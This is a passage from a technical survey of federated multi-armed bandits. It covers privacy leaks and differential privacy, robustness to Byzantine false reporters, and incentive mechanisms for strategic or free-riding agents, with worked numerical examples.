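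Frequent reports can also reveal individual results. Suppose an agent's average for an arm is 0.7 after ten pulls and 0.727 after eleven. The number of successes rose from seven to eight, so the eleventh pull was a success. With longer phases, the server learns only the number of successes in each phase.

Agents can learn about one another from the server's replies. Fed1-UCB returns only a list of surviving arms, but PF-UCB sends everyone the common averages. With two agents, if one has an average of 0.9 for an arm and receives a common average of 0.6, it can calculate that the other's average is 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3. With three agents, each can calculate only the sum of the other two averages. But if two of them share their averages, they can calculate the third agent's.

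Removing the server doesn't solve this. In Gossip_UCB, an agent's running estimate for each arm starts as the result of that arm's first pull, so neighbours who exchange estimates at the first step see each other's raw results.

Cryptography can hide individual reports from the server. *PRECAD* (2021), a system for federated learning, uses additive secret sharing, in which each participant splits its number into random parts and sends each part to a different server. Suppose the three agents report their averages for A in hundredths, as 90, 30 and 30, and two servers do all sums modulo 1,009:

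| | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 | Sum modulo 1,009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 700 | 399 | 90 |
| Agent 2 | 250 | 789 | 30 |
| Agent 3 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 962 | 197 | 150 |

Each part looks like a random number on its own. The servers publish only their totals, which give the correct common average of 0.5. Individual reports stay hidden as long as the two servers do not collude.

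*SAMBA*, a framework for encrypted federated bandits, earns exactly the same total reward as the unencrypted algorithms, with extra computation that grows in proportion to the input. But each participant in *SAMBA* holds the data for one arm, so it doesn't need to average different participants' feedback on the same arm. *Secure Protocols for Best Arm Identification Using Secret Sharing* (2025) splits the calculation between several aggregation nodes and a comparator, so that no party sees all the rewards or the ranking of the arms.

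Encryption does not limit what the correct answer reveals. Two agents can still subtract their own averages from the common one. If agent 3 leaves between two rounds and the sum for A falls from 1.5 to 1.2, anyone who sees both sums can calculate that agent 3's average was 0.3.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from an output, whatever else they know. A randomised algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two sets of data $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one entry, and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

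$$\mathbb{P}[\mathcal{A}(X)\in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{P}[\mathcal{A}(X')\in O].$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing one entry can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and at $\varepsilon = 5$ it is 148, which gives little protection. A looser version adds a small probability $\delta$ to this bound.

The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing one result changes their sum by at most 1. It is then enough to add Laplace noise with scale $1/\varepsilon$ to the sum, which gives the noise a standard deviation of $\sqrt2/\varepsilon$.

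The protection also depends on who adds the noise. *Locally Differentially Private Thresholding Bandits* (2025) distinguishes global privacy, where a trusted learner sees the raw rewards but its decisions must not reveal them, from local privacy, where the rewards pass through a privacy mechanism before they reach the learner. Agents need local privacy if they do not trust the server. *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (2025) uses local privacy because the agents fear the coordinator may pass their results on to others.

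What the guarantee protects depends on what counts as one entry. If an entry is a single result, an average of $n$ pulls needs noise with a standard deviation of only $\sqrt2/(n\varepsilon)$, or 0.0014 for a thousand pulls at $\varepsilon=1$. Agent 1's report for A would still be very close to 0.9. This much noise protects one patient among a hospital's thousand, but it does not protect a phone owner, because the average itself describes the owner's tastes.

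If the entry is an agent's whole history, changing it could move the average by up to 1. The noise then needs a standard deviation of 1.4 at $\varepsilon=1$, however many times the agent has pulled the arm. Averaging over $M$ agents reduces this to $1.4/\sqrt M$, so it takes 800 agents to reach 0.05, half the gap between A and D. This count is for a single report on a single arm. The noise acts like a larger between-agent spread, since only more agents can reduce it.

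*Federated Linear Contextual Bandits with User-level Differential Privacy* (2023) studies this stronger protection for rewards that depend on known features. If the agents do not trust the server, regret must grow by a factor of at least $\min\{1/\varepsilon, M\}$ or $\min\{1/\sqrt\varepsilon,\sqrt M\}$, depending on the conditions. With $M=100$ agents and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these factors are 10 and 3.2.

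### Fed_UCB

Fed_UCB, the private version of Gossip_UCB by Zhu and colleagues, protects individual results. This is hard because an agent's average keeps changing, and every version includes the earliest results. If the agent divided $\varepsilon$ equally among $T$ steps, each step would need noise of scale $T/\varepsilon$. With a million steps and $\varepsilon=1$, this noise would be as large as the largest possible sum of rewards.

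Fed_UCB instead adds noise to blocks of results. To calculate the sum at step 13, an agent writes 13 as 8 + 4 + 1 and adds up the blocks for steps 1–8, 9–12 and 13. Each block gets its own noise when the agent first uses it and keeps that noise. At step 14, the agent reuses the first two blocks and adds a new one for steps 13–14.

In a million steps, each result belongs to at most 20 blocks, so the agent can allot $\varepsilon/20$ to each block by adding noise of scale $20/\varepsilon$. A sum uses at most 20 blocks, so the standard deviation of its total noise is at most about $126/\varepsilon$. The noise grows slowly because doubling the number of steps adds only one block length.

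The agent also uses the noisy averages for its own choices, because its neighbours see how often it pulls each arm. At $\varepsilon=1$, the privacy noise in an average of $n$ pulls can reach $126/n$, which is larger than the sampling noise of $0.5/\sqrt n$ until $n$ is about 64,000.

The regret of each agent now has a term of order

$$\frac{MK}{\varepsilon}\,\log^{2.5}T.$$

Dividing $\varepsilon$ among the blocks adds one factor of $\log T$, and summing the noise of several blocks adds a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$. The other two factors of $\sqrt{\log T}$ both account for the same possibility of unusually large noise, so the exponent may be higher than necessary. For three agents and a million steps, the bound is about 698,000 pulls of arm A per agent at $\varepsilon=1$ and 154,000 at $\varepsilon=5$, compared with 33,000 without privacy.

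The printed algorithm adds no noise to the agents' first results, so neighbours may still see them, as in Gossip_UCB. Adding noise to these results as well would fix this.

Zhu and colleagues tested Fed_UCB at $\varepsilon=1$, 2 and 5. On artificial data, regret after 600,000 steps was roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, as the bound predicts. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 5 therefore cut regret to about a fifth, which means that privacy noise caused nearly all the regret even at $\varepsilon=5$.

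Fed_UCB's privacy guarantee covers each record separately, but a patient who returns to hospital may have several of the 101,766 diabetes records in the hospital test. For a patient with five records, the factor at $\varepsilon=1$ rises from about 2.7 to $e^5$, or about 148.

### Cheaper privacy, and a failed guarantee

Phased elimination can provide this kind of privacy with much less noise. If each report uses only results from the latest phase, every result enters one report and needs noise only once. At $\varepsilon=1$, about 1,100 pulls are enough to keep the privacy noise in one agent's average below 0.025, a quarter of A's gap, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure. Fed1-UCB may need ten times as many pulls per agent to overcome sampling noise alone. If each phase is twice as long as the one before, ignoring older results discards only about half the data.

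Li and Song (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Communication-Efficient Federated Multi-Armed Bandits*, combine elimination with private exchanges at the end of each phase. Their methods work with a server, without one, or with a mix of both. Demirel and colleagues credit them with lower regret and a smaller privacy penalty than Fed_UCB. For a single learner that may see the raw rewards, regret of order $\log T$ is possible. The upper and lower bounds for that case already matched in order, and *Optimal Regret of Bandits Under Differential Privacy* improves both to narrow the remaining gap.

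Privacy proofs can also be wrong. *On Differentially Private Federated Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhou and Chowdhury, 2024) found that the leading algorithm for this problem did not provide the claimed privacy, and that its regret bound was incorrect because the noise had been miscalculated. Ordinary experiments are unlikely to expose such errors, because an algorithm that leaks data can still have low regret.

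### How false reports move an average

An agent may send false numbers because of a broken sensor, a hijacked device or a wish to influence the outcome. Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if its messages can be arbitrary, after a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors.

To move an average over $M$ agents by $s$, one agent has to change its report by $Ms$. In the four-arm example, agent 2 could report 0.2 for D instead of 0.6. D's average would fall to 0.47, below A's 0.5, and the report would look ordinary. In a group of a thousand, a single agent could push D below A by reporting slightly less than −100. The server could reject reports outside the range from 0 to 1, which limits each agent's influence on an average to $1/M$. That stops one false reporter in a large group, but a fifth of the group acting together could still change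 the result.

### A median of group averages

Demirel and colleagues replace the average with a median of group averages in their algorithm Fed-MoM-UCB. After each phase, the server does the following:

1. It divides the agents at random into groups of equal size.
2. For each arm, it averages the reports within each group.
3. It takes the median of the group averages as its estimate of the common mean.
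4. It discards arms that are clearly worse than the leader.

If two of ten agents send false reports, the server could split the agents into five groups of two and average each group's reports. The false reports can distort at most two of these averages. Even if both become enormous, the median of the five averages still lies within the range of the three honest ones.

The method works for any share $\lambda$ of false reporters below one half, if the server knows an upper limit on the share in advance. The server needs more than $2\lambda M$ groups to keep honest groups in the majority even if every false reporter lands in a different group. Each group must therefore have fewer than $1/(2\lambda)$ agents, which allows groups of up to 49 if 1% of agents are false, four if 10% are, and two if 20% are.

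These limits do not depend on $M$. A larger pool also contains more false reporters, so the server has to form more groups rather than bigger ones. In a plain average, honest agents' deviations cancel out as more agents join, but with groups of fixed size $B$, each honest group's average keeps a spread of $\sigma_c/\sqrt B$.

The median of such averages may not approach the common mean as the number of groups grows. If a fifth of the groups send false reports, all of them low, the overall median falls at the 37.5th percentile of the honest groups. If the deviations are normal, this is about $0.32\,\sigma_c/\sqrt B$ below the common mean. Adding recruits makes the estimate of that percentile more precise but does not move it closer to the mean.

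The median can be wrong even if everyone is honest. If the three types of agent are equally common, a third of them have an own mean of 0.9 for A and the rest have 0.3. With groups of one, the median is 0.3, although A's common mean is 0.5. An arm worth 0.4 to everyone would then wrongly beat A.

Fed-MoM-UCB therefore guarantees to discard only arms whose gap exceeds a fixed margin,

$$\omega = 8\sigma_c\sqrt{\frac{\log 2}{B}\cdot\frac{4\eta-1}{2\eta-1}}, \qquad \eta = 1-\frac{\lambda}{a},$$

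where $a$ is the planned number of groups per agent. With high probability, the regret from arms beyond this margin is of order $\log T$. The server recruits all its agents at the start, since later recruits would not reduce the margin.

For $\lambda=0.2$ and groups of one, the margin $\omega$ is about $14\sigma_c$, while the error for normally distributed deviations is only $0.32\sigma_c$, so most of the margin comes from the proof. In the four-arm example, where $\sigma_c=0.3$, the margin would be 4.2. Gaps between arms cannot exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee would not cover any arm.

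A better estimator could reduce the margin but could not remove it. Suppose a fifth of all reports rate D very low. They could come from false reporters, or from an honest minority for whom D is bad. The reports are the same in both cases, but the common mean of D is different. A robust method protects the group from false reporters by giving less weight to unusual reports, which also reduces the influence of honest minorities.

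### Fed-MoM-UCB against Fed2-UCB

Demirel and colleagues compared the two algorithms on ten arms with common means from 0.4 to 0.95. They treated the best three arms, with means of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95, as acceptable choices. False reporters sent values between 0 and 0.1 for these arms. In a stronger attack, they also sent values between 0.9 and 1 for the other seven.

Simple arithmetic explains Fed2-UCB's results. The table compares the average reports for the best arm with those for the best unacceptable arm, whose true mean is 0.75.

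| Attack | Average for best arm | Average for 0.75 arm | Fed2-UCB's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 20% false | 0.77 | 0.79 | Unacceptable |
| Mild, 20% false | 0.77 | 0.75 | Acceptable |
| Mild, 25% false | 0.725 | 0.75 | Unacceptable |

Fed-MoM-UCB discarded all seven unacceptable arms in each case. Under the strong attack, it recruited 89 agents. Fed2-UCB recruited an average of 1,237 when it added ten per phase and 16,710 when it doubled the number of new agents each phase. Recruiting more agents increased Fed2-UCB's regret because they all ended up pulling the wrong arm.

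Under the mild attack with 20% false reporters, Fed2-UCB had lower regret than Fed-MoM-UCB. Fed-MoM-UCB's wide confidence intervals delayed the end of its search, so it kept exchanging messages after it had discarded every unacceptable arm. Robustness is a disadvantage when the attack is too weak to change the answer, but the server's operator usually cannot know this in advance.

The tests were favourable to the median in other ways. The between-agent spread was only 0.01, so honest agents hardly disagreed. Regret was also measured without distinguishing between acceptable arms, so settling on an arm worth 0.8 instead of 0.95 would have counted as no loss. And the groups in these tests had one agent each, which makes the method a plain median. In a separate test with 10% false reporters and a margin of about 0.1, groups of two needed 123 agents in total, while groups of four needed 362 and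 had higher regret.

### When honest agents agree on what is good

The permanent margin disappears if honest agents have no fixed differences. Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits*, study a recommender system in which an item's mean reward depends on its $d$ features, with the same weights for every agent. At each step, each agent chooses from its own random list of items, so agents' data differ, but these differences average out over time.

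At fixed intervals, the agents report which features they have tried and what rewards they received. The server combines the reports with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. In one dimension, this is the ordinary median. Moving a distant report further away hardly changes its influence, so a minority of reports cannot move the result arbitrarily far.

If more than half of the agents are always reliable, the regret over steps on which agents are not under attack is of order

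$$d\,M\,T^{3/4},$$

up to logarithmic factors, with about $\sqrt T$ communication rounds. The server does not need to know how many agents are false. For a million steps, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for the $\sqrt T$ rate that is possible without attacks. The rate is higher because the geometric median's error can affect features that agents have rarely tried, where there is little data to correct it. The algorithm has to use wider confidence intervals to allow for this. It is not known whether any algorithm can do better without knowing the share of false reporters.

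The fixed schedule also guards against hijacked agents. Earlier algorithms let agents request a round when they had enough new data. This took far fewer rounds than a fixed schedule, but a hijacked agent could request one at every step.

In the private variant, the server adds the noise, because a hijacked agent could leave it out. Agents must therefore trust the server with their summaries, and the noise protects them only from one another. One entry here is a whole message, so a message that covers more steps needs more noise. Regret has the same order in $T$ but grows by a factor of $\sqrt d$ and in proportion to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. Jadbabaie and colleagues adapted their noise mechanism from the algorithm in which Zhou and Chowdhury later found errors, so the exact bound needs checking.

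If the server knows that at most a share $\lambda\le 1/4$ of agents send false reports, it can take the geometric median of group averages. The private variant's regret then scales with $T$ as $\lambda^{1/4}T^{3/4}+\sqrt T$. With 1% false reporters and a million steps, this expression is about 11,000, instead of the 32,000 given by $T^{3/4}$.

Agents in a network have to filter their neighbours' reports themselves. Hu, Wang and Chen propose a method for this in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*. According to their proof, an agent can identify a neighbour as false if that neighbour claims fewer pulls than the common schedule requires. The agent then drops the highest and lowest averages, so that any false average it keeps lies between two honest ones. This is useful only if honest averages all estimate the same value. With heterogeneous feedback, the filter could remove the honest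 reports that matter most.

### Why privacy makes false reports harder to stop

The server needs to see individual reports to take a median, but secret sharing shows it only their total. An agent could subtract 100 from that total without the server knowing who did it. Agents can attach cryptographic proofs that their reports lie between 0 and 1 without revealing the reports. This limits each agent's influence, but the server still can't take a median.

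A compromise is to use secret sharing within each group and then take the median of the group averages, so the server would see only one number per group. But tolerating more false reporters requires smaller groups, which hide each agent's report less well. An agent can hide among 48 others if 1% of agents may report falsely, but with only one other if 20% may.

Noise causes a different problem by making honest reports look as varied as false ones. Suppose agents add Laplace noise of scale 1 to protect their whole histories at $\varepsilon=1$, and a fifth of them send very low values. Even if all the honest agents have the same own mean, the median falls by 0.29, regardless of the number of agents. Without the noise, the same attack would not move the median.

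False reports do the most damage when they are introduced after the privacy noise is added. Suppose each agent reports only a success or a failure, and randomly flips the answer 47.5% of the time to achieve $\varepsilon=0.1$. The server corrects for the flips by multiplying the difference between the observed success rate and one half by 20. If 1% of agents skip the flipping and always report a success, the estimate for an arm with a mean of 0.5 rises to 0.6. If they start from a false success but flip it as often as everyone else, the estimate rises only to 0.505. Zhou and Zhang analyse both cases in *Locally Private and Robust Multi-Armed Bandits* and find that corruption after the noise leads to worse guarantees.

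*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same conflict is unavoidable in distributed learning if agents want privacy from everyone else, including the server. The paper derives its lower bound from the problem of estimating a mean, which a federated bandit also has to do for every arm.

*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial exception. When the privacy noise is already large, adding more reduces the generalisation error, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. But a model that learns almost nothing from its data can also have a small generalisation error. The server needs accurate estimates of the means to find the common best arm, and more noise makes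 the estimates less accurate.

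## When agents follow their own interest

The algorithms so far assume that every honest agent pulls the arms the server assigns. An agent that keeps its own reward has reason to disobey. In the four-arm example, agent 1 earns 0.9 per step from A and 0.6 from D, the common best arm, so it would gain 0.3 per step by switching to A. Agents 2 and 3 would gain 0.2 and 0.1 per step by switching to their own best arms.

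Even an agent that accepts D may also be tempted to skip exploration. Over a million steps, Fed1-UCB may require each agent to pull B about 2,800 times and C about 1,200 times. Agent 1 would earn about 1,700 more by playing D at those steps and letting the others explore. But only agent 1 can observe how B and C perform for it, so the server would lack data it needs to estimate the common means.

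### What a free rider gains

Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, calculate how much an agent gains by free riding when all agents have identical arms. A lone learner's regret must grow with $\log t$, but a free rider that watches one other learner can keep its regret below a constant. If the other learner has pulled every arm at least $\gamma\log t$ times by step $t$, for a large enough $\gamma$, the chance that its results rank the arms wrongly falls faster than $1/t$. The free rider's total expected loss therefore stays bounded however long it plays.

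A free rider can sometimes identify the best arm without seeing another learner's rewards. A learner with low regret pulls the best arm most of the time, so its pull counts are enough.

Copying is less useful when agents differ. If agent 1 copied agent 2, it would settle on B, which is worth only 0.2 to it. Jung and colleagues also study agents who weight an arm's features differently. A free rider can still have bounded regret if its weights are a suitable combination of the other agents' weights, but it has to know those weights and the other agents' rewards. Free riding is easier in a federated bandit with a common goal, because the server sends every agent the list of surviving arms.

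### Excluding agents that stop exploring

Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, show that agents can keep one another exploring without any payments. In their protocol, CAOS, each step runs as follows:

1. Each agent compares what it expects to earn in the group with what it expects to earn alone. If the group offers no advantage, it leaves for good.
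2. The remaining agents pull the arms that a cooperative algorithm assigns, and tell one another which arms they pulled.
3. They share their rewards only with agents that pulled the assigned arm.
4. They forward all the rewards they receive, so that everyone in the group has the same data.

If agents shared rewards before revealing their choices, an agent could play its favourite arm, collect the others' results and then leave. With the order above, following the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by deviating while the others comply. When the cooperative algorithm is UCB, each agent's expected regret is of order $\sum_k \log T/(M\Delta_k) + K$, about what obedient agents would achieve.

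In another equilibrium, one agent explores and broadcasts its results while all the others free-ride. The explorer cannot gain by stopping, because nobody else would take over.

Unequal exploration can also break up a group. Barnea and colleagues describe an algorithm that picks one agent at random to do most of the exploring. Suppose that agent's regret would be $2R$ in the group but $R$ if it learned alone. It leaves as soon as it learns of its role, and the algorithm picks another, until everyone has left. If they had all stayed, the average regret in a large group would have been far below $R$.

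CAOS assumes that all agents have identical arms and cannot falsify their rewards. In addition, exclusion deters only agents that need the others' data. Agent 1 can discover by itself that A is its favourite, so it would lose nothing by leaving the group.

### Changing the rewards that agents see

In *Reward Teaching for Federated Multi-armed Bandits* (Shi, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the agents run ordinary bandit algorithms on their own rewards and never follow instructions. The server observes each agent's choice and reward, and can replace the reward with another number between 0 and 1 before the agent receives it. It tries to keep both the regret, measured by the common mean rewards, and the total size of its adjustments low.

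Two simple methods each achieve only one of these aims. The server could guess the common best arm and set the rewards of all other arms to 0. This takes few adjustments, but a wrong guess leads to regret that grows in proportion to $T$. If the server could observe common rewards, it could show agents those instead of their local rewards. The agents would then find the right arm, but the server would have to keep adjusting rewards indefinitely.

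The algorithm Teaching-After-Learning, or TAL, has two phases. For agents that use UCB, they work like this:

- **Learning.** The server replaces every reward with 1. All arms look equally good, so the agents pull them equally often. The server meanwhile averages the true rewards until one arm's confidence interval lies above all the others.
- **Teaching.** The server shows the true rewards of that arm and replaces all other rewards with 0.

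For the four-arm example and a million steps, the learning phase may take about 27,000 pulls of each arm by each agent. Each agent has then recorded 27,000 perfect rewards from A and must receive about 18,000 zeros before A's average falls to 0.6, the true mean of D. The same applies to B and C. The group's regret is about 81,000, and the adjustments total about 243,000. Without the server's intervention, each agent would play its favourite, and the regret would be about 600,000.

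Write $\mu_{*,m}$ for agent $m$'s own mean for the common best arm. Shi and colleagues prove that the regret with UCB agents is at most of order

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0}\Delta_k\left[\frac{1}{\mu_{*,m}\,M\,\Delta_{\min}^2}+\frac{1}{\mu_{*,m}^2}\right]\log T.$$

The adjustments have a similar bound, so both grow as $M\log T$. This growth rate is unavoidable because a UCB agent pulls every arm on the order of $\log T$ times, regardless of the rewards it receives. Fed1-UCB's exploration loss, by contrast, does not grow with the number of agents.

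The bound also implies that an agent is harder to teach if its own mean for the common best arm is low. If that mean were 0.1, the agent would need nine zeros from every other arm for each perfect reward it remembered from that arm. If the mean were 0, the method would fail, because the common best arm could never look better than the rest.

A second algorithm, Teaching-While-Learning, sets an arm's rewards to 0 as soon as the server can rule out that arm. In the example, the server can rule out arm C after at most about 1,600 pulls per agent. The bound then uses each arm's own gap in place of the smallest gap.

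Shi and colleagues tested both algorithms with five agents, five arms and 50,000 steps. They used one fixed problem, in which two agents already preferred the common best arm, and 100 random ones. The two algorithms kept both regret and adjustments fairly low, while each simple method did badly on one of these measures. The algorithms also worked with a mixture of agent types, and on film ratings with 15 groups of users and 15 groups of films.

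The server's settings mattered, however. Agents that use Thompson sampling may explore very unevenly when the server sets every reward to 1, and results with that setting were unstable. Setting the rewards to 0 during learning worked better. The server therefore benefits from knowing which algorithms the agents use, although it never has to change them.

Reward teaching does not keep feedback private, because the server sees every individual reward. It also assumes that agents cannot detect the changes and do not try to outwit the server.

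### Paying agents to share

An agent may also refuse to report because sharing uses bandwidth or exposes its data. In *Incentivized Communication for Federated Bandits*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) assume that each agent has a fixed cost of sharing and takes part only if it receives at least that much in return. They also assume that mean rewards depend on known features in the same way for every agent, so each agent's data are useful to the others.

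The server can first offer agents the pooled data in exchange for their own. If there is only one mean to estimate, the formula for the value of the offered data reduces to $n'/n$ for an agent that has $n$ results and would receive $n'$ more. An offer of 300 results is worth 3 to an agent with 100 results but only 0.3 to one with 1,000, so the agents with the most data are the hardest to attract. When one of them declines, the offer to the others shrinks, and they may decline too. In the worst case nobody shares, and regret is of the same order as without communication.

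The algorithm Inc-FedUCB therefore also pays agents to share information. The server chooses a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and pays enough agents to bring the pooled information to at least that share of the total, measured by a ratio of determinants. In simulations with 50 agents, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.3 cut payments by 53% to 70%, depending on the cost of sharing, and changed regret by less than 2%. But Inc-FedUCB relies on the costs that agents report, so agents could earn more by exaggerating them.

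Truth-FedBan, from *Incentivized Truthful Communication for Federated Bandits* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024), removes the incentive for agents to misreport their costs. The server selects agents that offer a lot of information for their reported cost. It then pays each one the highest cost that the agent could have reported and still been selected. This threshold depends only on the other agents' reports.

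Suppose the server needs data from any two of three agents, whose costs are 3, 5 and 8. It selects the two cheapest and pays each of them 8. The agent with a cost of 3 would still get 8 if it reported 7, and would lose its profit of 5 if it reported 9. If the agent with a cost of 8 reported 4, the server would select it but pay it only 5, so it would lose 3. In general, truthful agents never lose by taking part, and a false report either changes nothing or makes the agent worse off, as long as lowering a reported cost never causes the server to drop an agent.

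To get honest reports, the server has to pay the agents more than it costs them to provide the data, in this example 16 instead of 8. If the server needed all three agents, there would be no highest acceptable report, and the payment would be infinite. This is a serious problem for the exact model, where each agent's means can come only from that agent. A server that samples agents from a population can replace one recruit with another, which keeps payments finite.

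Wei and colleagues prove that a low enough $\beta$ prevents infinite payments and that a high enough $\beta$ keeps regret near the optimum. In a case like their test, with 25 agents and five features, no value of $\beta$ satisfies both conditions. The regret guarantee requires $\beta$ above about 0.94, while the payment guarantee, after a thousand steps and with standard scaling, requires it below about $3\times10^{-12}$.

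They also state that the total cost of the selected agents is close to the lowest possible. The printed proof applies a theorem about non-negative quantities to a quantity that is never positive, so this claim needs a new proof.

In the simulations, a single agent gained nothing by misreporting its cost, but payments rose when many agents exaggerated together. Wei and colleagues leave open whether an agent could exaggerate long enough to become indispensable and then demand any price.

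### Selling the pooled data

In *Pay to Learn, Share to Earn* (Pavamana and Singh, 2026), the server pays agents $S$ for every result they share and charges them $B$ each time they buy the others' new results for one arm. An agent considers buying only for arms it cannot yet distinguish from the best. It buys when there are at least $B$ times as many new results for an arm as it already has. If $B = 3$, an agent with 100 results for an arm waits until 300 new ones are available. Buying them brings its total to 400, which halves the width of its confidence interval.

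Each purchase multiplies an agent's data by at least $B+1$, so purchases soon become rare. The group's regret from pulling inferior arms is at most about

$$\min\{M,\,B+1\}\sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0}\frac{8\log T}{\Delta_k},$$

apart from terms that do not grow with $T$. Payments add up to order $B\log T$ per agent. With 50 agents, two arms 0.1 apart, a price of 3 and a million steps, the guarantee allows each agent a loss of about 90 from its pulls and 50 from its purchases. The corresponding figure for an agent learning alone is about 1,100.

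This is not an equilibrium result, and the model has no participation condition. Agents always share, whatever the value of $S$, and Pavamana and Singh leave the choice of whether to share as a question for later work. They also fix the buying rule in advance instead of deriving it from the agents' interests, so an agent would follow it even just before the last step, when new data could hardly be worth the price.

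The tests used 20 arms and 10,000 steps. At low prices, agents had much lower regret than when learning alone, but this advantage shrank as the price rose. With $S=0.01$, the server earned the most at a price of about 10 for 20 agents and about 45 for 50 agents. At a price of 45, the factor $\min\{M,B+1\}$ is 46, compared with 50 for isolated agents, so the guarantee is hardly better than without cooperation. A server that maximises its profit may therefore remove most of the benefit of sharing.

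All agents in this model have identical arms, so each could find the best one alone and buys data only to find it sooner. In the four-arm example, buying the others' results for A would move agent 1's estimate from 0.9 towards 0.5. This would help agent 1 find the common mean, but it would still earn more by playing A.

### Two players who value each other's reward

An agent that cares about the others may explore without being paid. Brânzei and Peres study a game in which two players choose between an arm that succeeds with a known probability $p$ and a risky arm whose unknown success rate is the same for both players. Each player sees which arm the other pulls, but not the result, and gives weight $\lambda$ to the other's reward. Here $\beta$ is the factor by which rewards are discounted at each step.

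A lone player tries the risky arm if $p$ is below a threshold $g$, called the Gittins index. The index is higher than the risky arm's expected success rate $m$ because the player may learn that the arm is good and keep using it.

For rivals, with $\lambda=-1$, exploring is less attractive. Suppose Alice tries the risky arm first. Bob can stay with the safe arm for one more step and then copy each of her moves one step later. Alice bears the risk, and Bob gets nearly the same benefit. Rivals therefore never explore when

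$$p > \frac{\beta m+g}{1+\beta}.$$

They still explore if $p$ is only slightly above $m$, since a private result gives Alice a brief advantage. Copying has the opposite effect for partners ($\lambda=1$), because Alice also values what Bob gains from her discovery.

If every success rate of the risky arm is equally likely at first and $\beta=0.9$, the results of Brânzei and Peres give these thresholds:

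| Players | Explore if the safe arm's success rate is below |
|---|---|
| Rivals | A value between 0.54 and 0.61 |
| One player alone | 0.70 |
| Partners | A value between 0.705 and 0.974 |

Rivalry clearly reduces exploration here, while the proved increase from cooperation is tiny. The true increase may be much larger.

When players care only about themselves ($\lambda=0$), at least one of them eventually explores whenever a lone player would. If a lone player would explore but $p$ is too high for rivals to do so, then in any equilibrium where the players act rationally at every stage, both earn more than they would alone because they learn from each other's choices.

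Rivals and selfish players eventually settle on the same arm, but partners may not. In one equilibrium, Bob keeps returning to an inferior arm because Alice would otherwise play it forever. Her threat is not credible, since carrying it out would hurt them both. Brânzei and Peres analyse exploration only for rivals ($\lambda=-1$), selfish players ($\lambda=0$) and partners ($\lambda=1$), so their results do not show how much players would explore if they cared only partly about each other.

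### Comparing the remedies

A server facing selfish agents could adjust their rewards, pay for their data, or give their own rewards some weight in a mixed objective.

| Remedy | What the server needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting rewards | Control over every reward before the agent sees it | Regret and adjustments of order $M\log T$, and a lasting loss of own reward for the agents |
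| Paying for data | Agents' costs of sharing, or a payment rule that makes them report these truthfully | At least those costs, and usually more under a truthful rule |
| Partial weight on own reward | A mixing weight and the agents' averages | Common reward, whenever an agent leaves the common best arm |

Of the three methods, only adjusting rewards makes selfish agents play D. The server rarely has to intervene, because agents rarely try arms that seem worthless. Open compensation would take 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 in reward per step for as long as the agents play, which equals the group's whole gain from playing D instead of the three favourites. Adjusting rewards works only if agents never discover A's true value, or if the server can withhold the reward. A shopping platform can withhold a seller's bonus, for example, but a server cannot change the recovery a hospital observes in its own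 patients.

Giving partial weight to each agent's own rewards reduces the temptation to deviate but doesn't remove it. At a mixing weight of 0.3, only agent 1 may play its favourite arm, so the other two are still tempted to leave D. The temptation disappears for all three only above 0.75, when nobody plays the common best arm. The agents would also still have to explore for one another.

Payment works for agents that accept the common goal but find sharing costly. It does not affect which arm they play afterwards or ensure that they report their data truthfully. Truth-FedBan bases its payments on agents' reported costs and the features their data cover, not on the rewards they report. Agent 2 could therefore be paid and still report false rewards to keep the group from choosing D.
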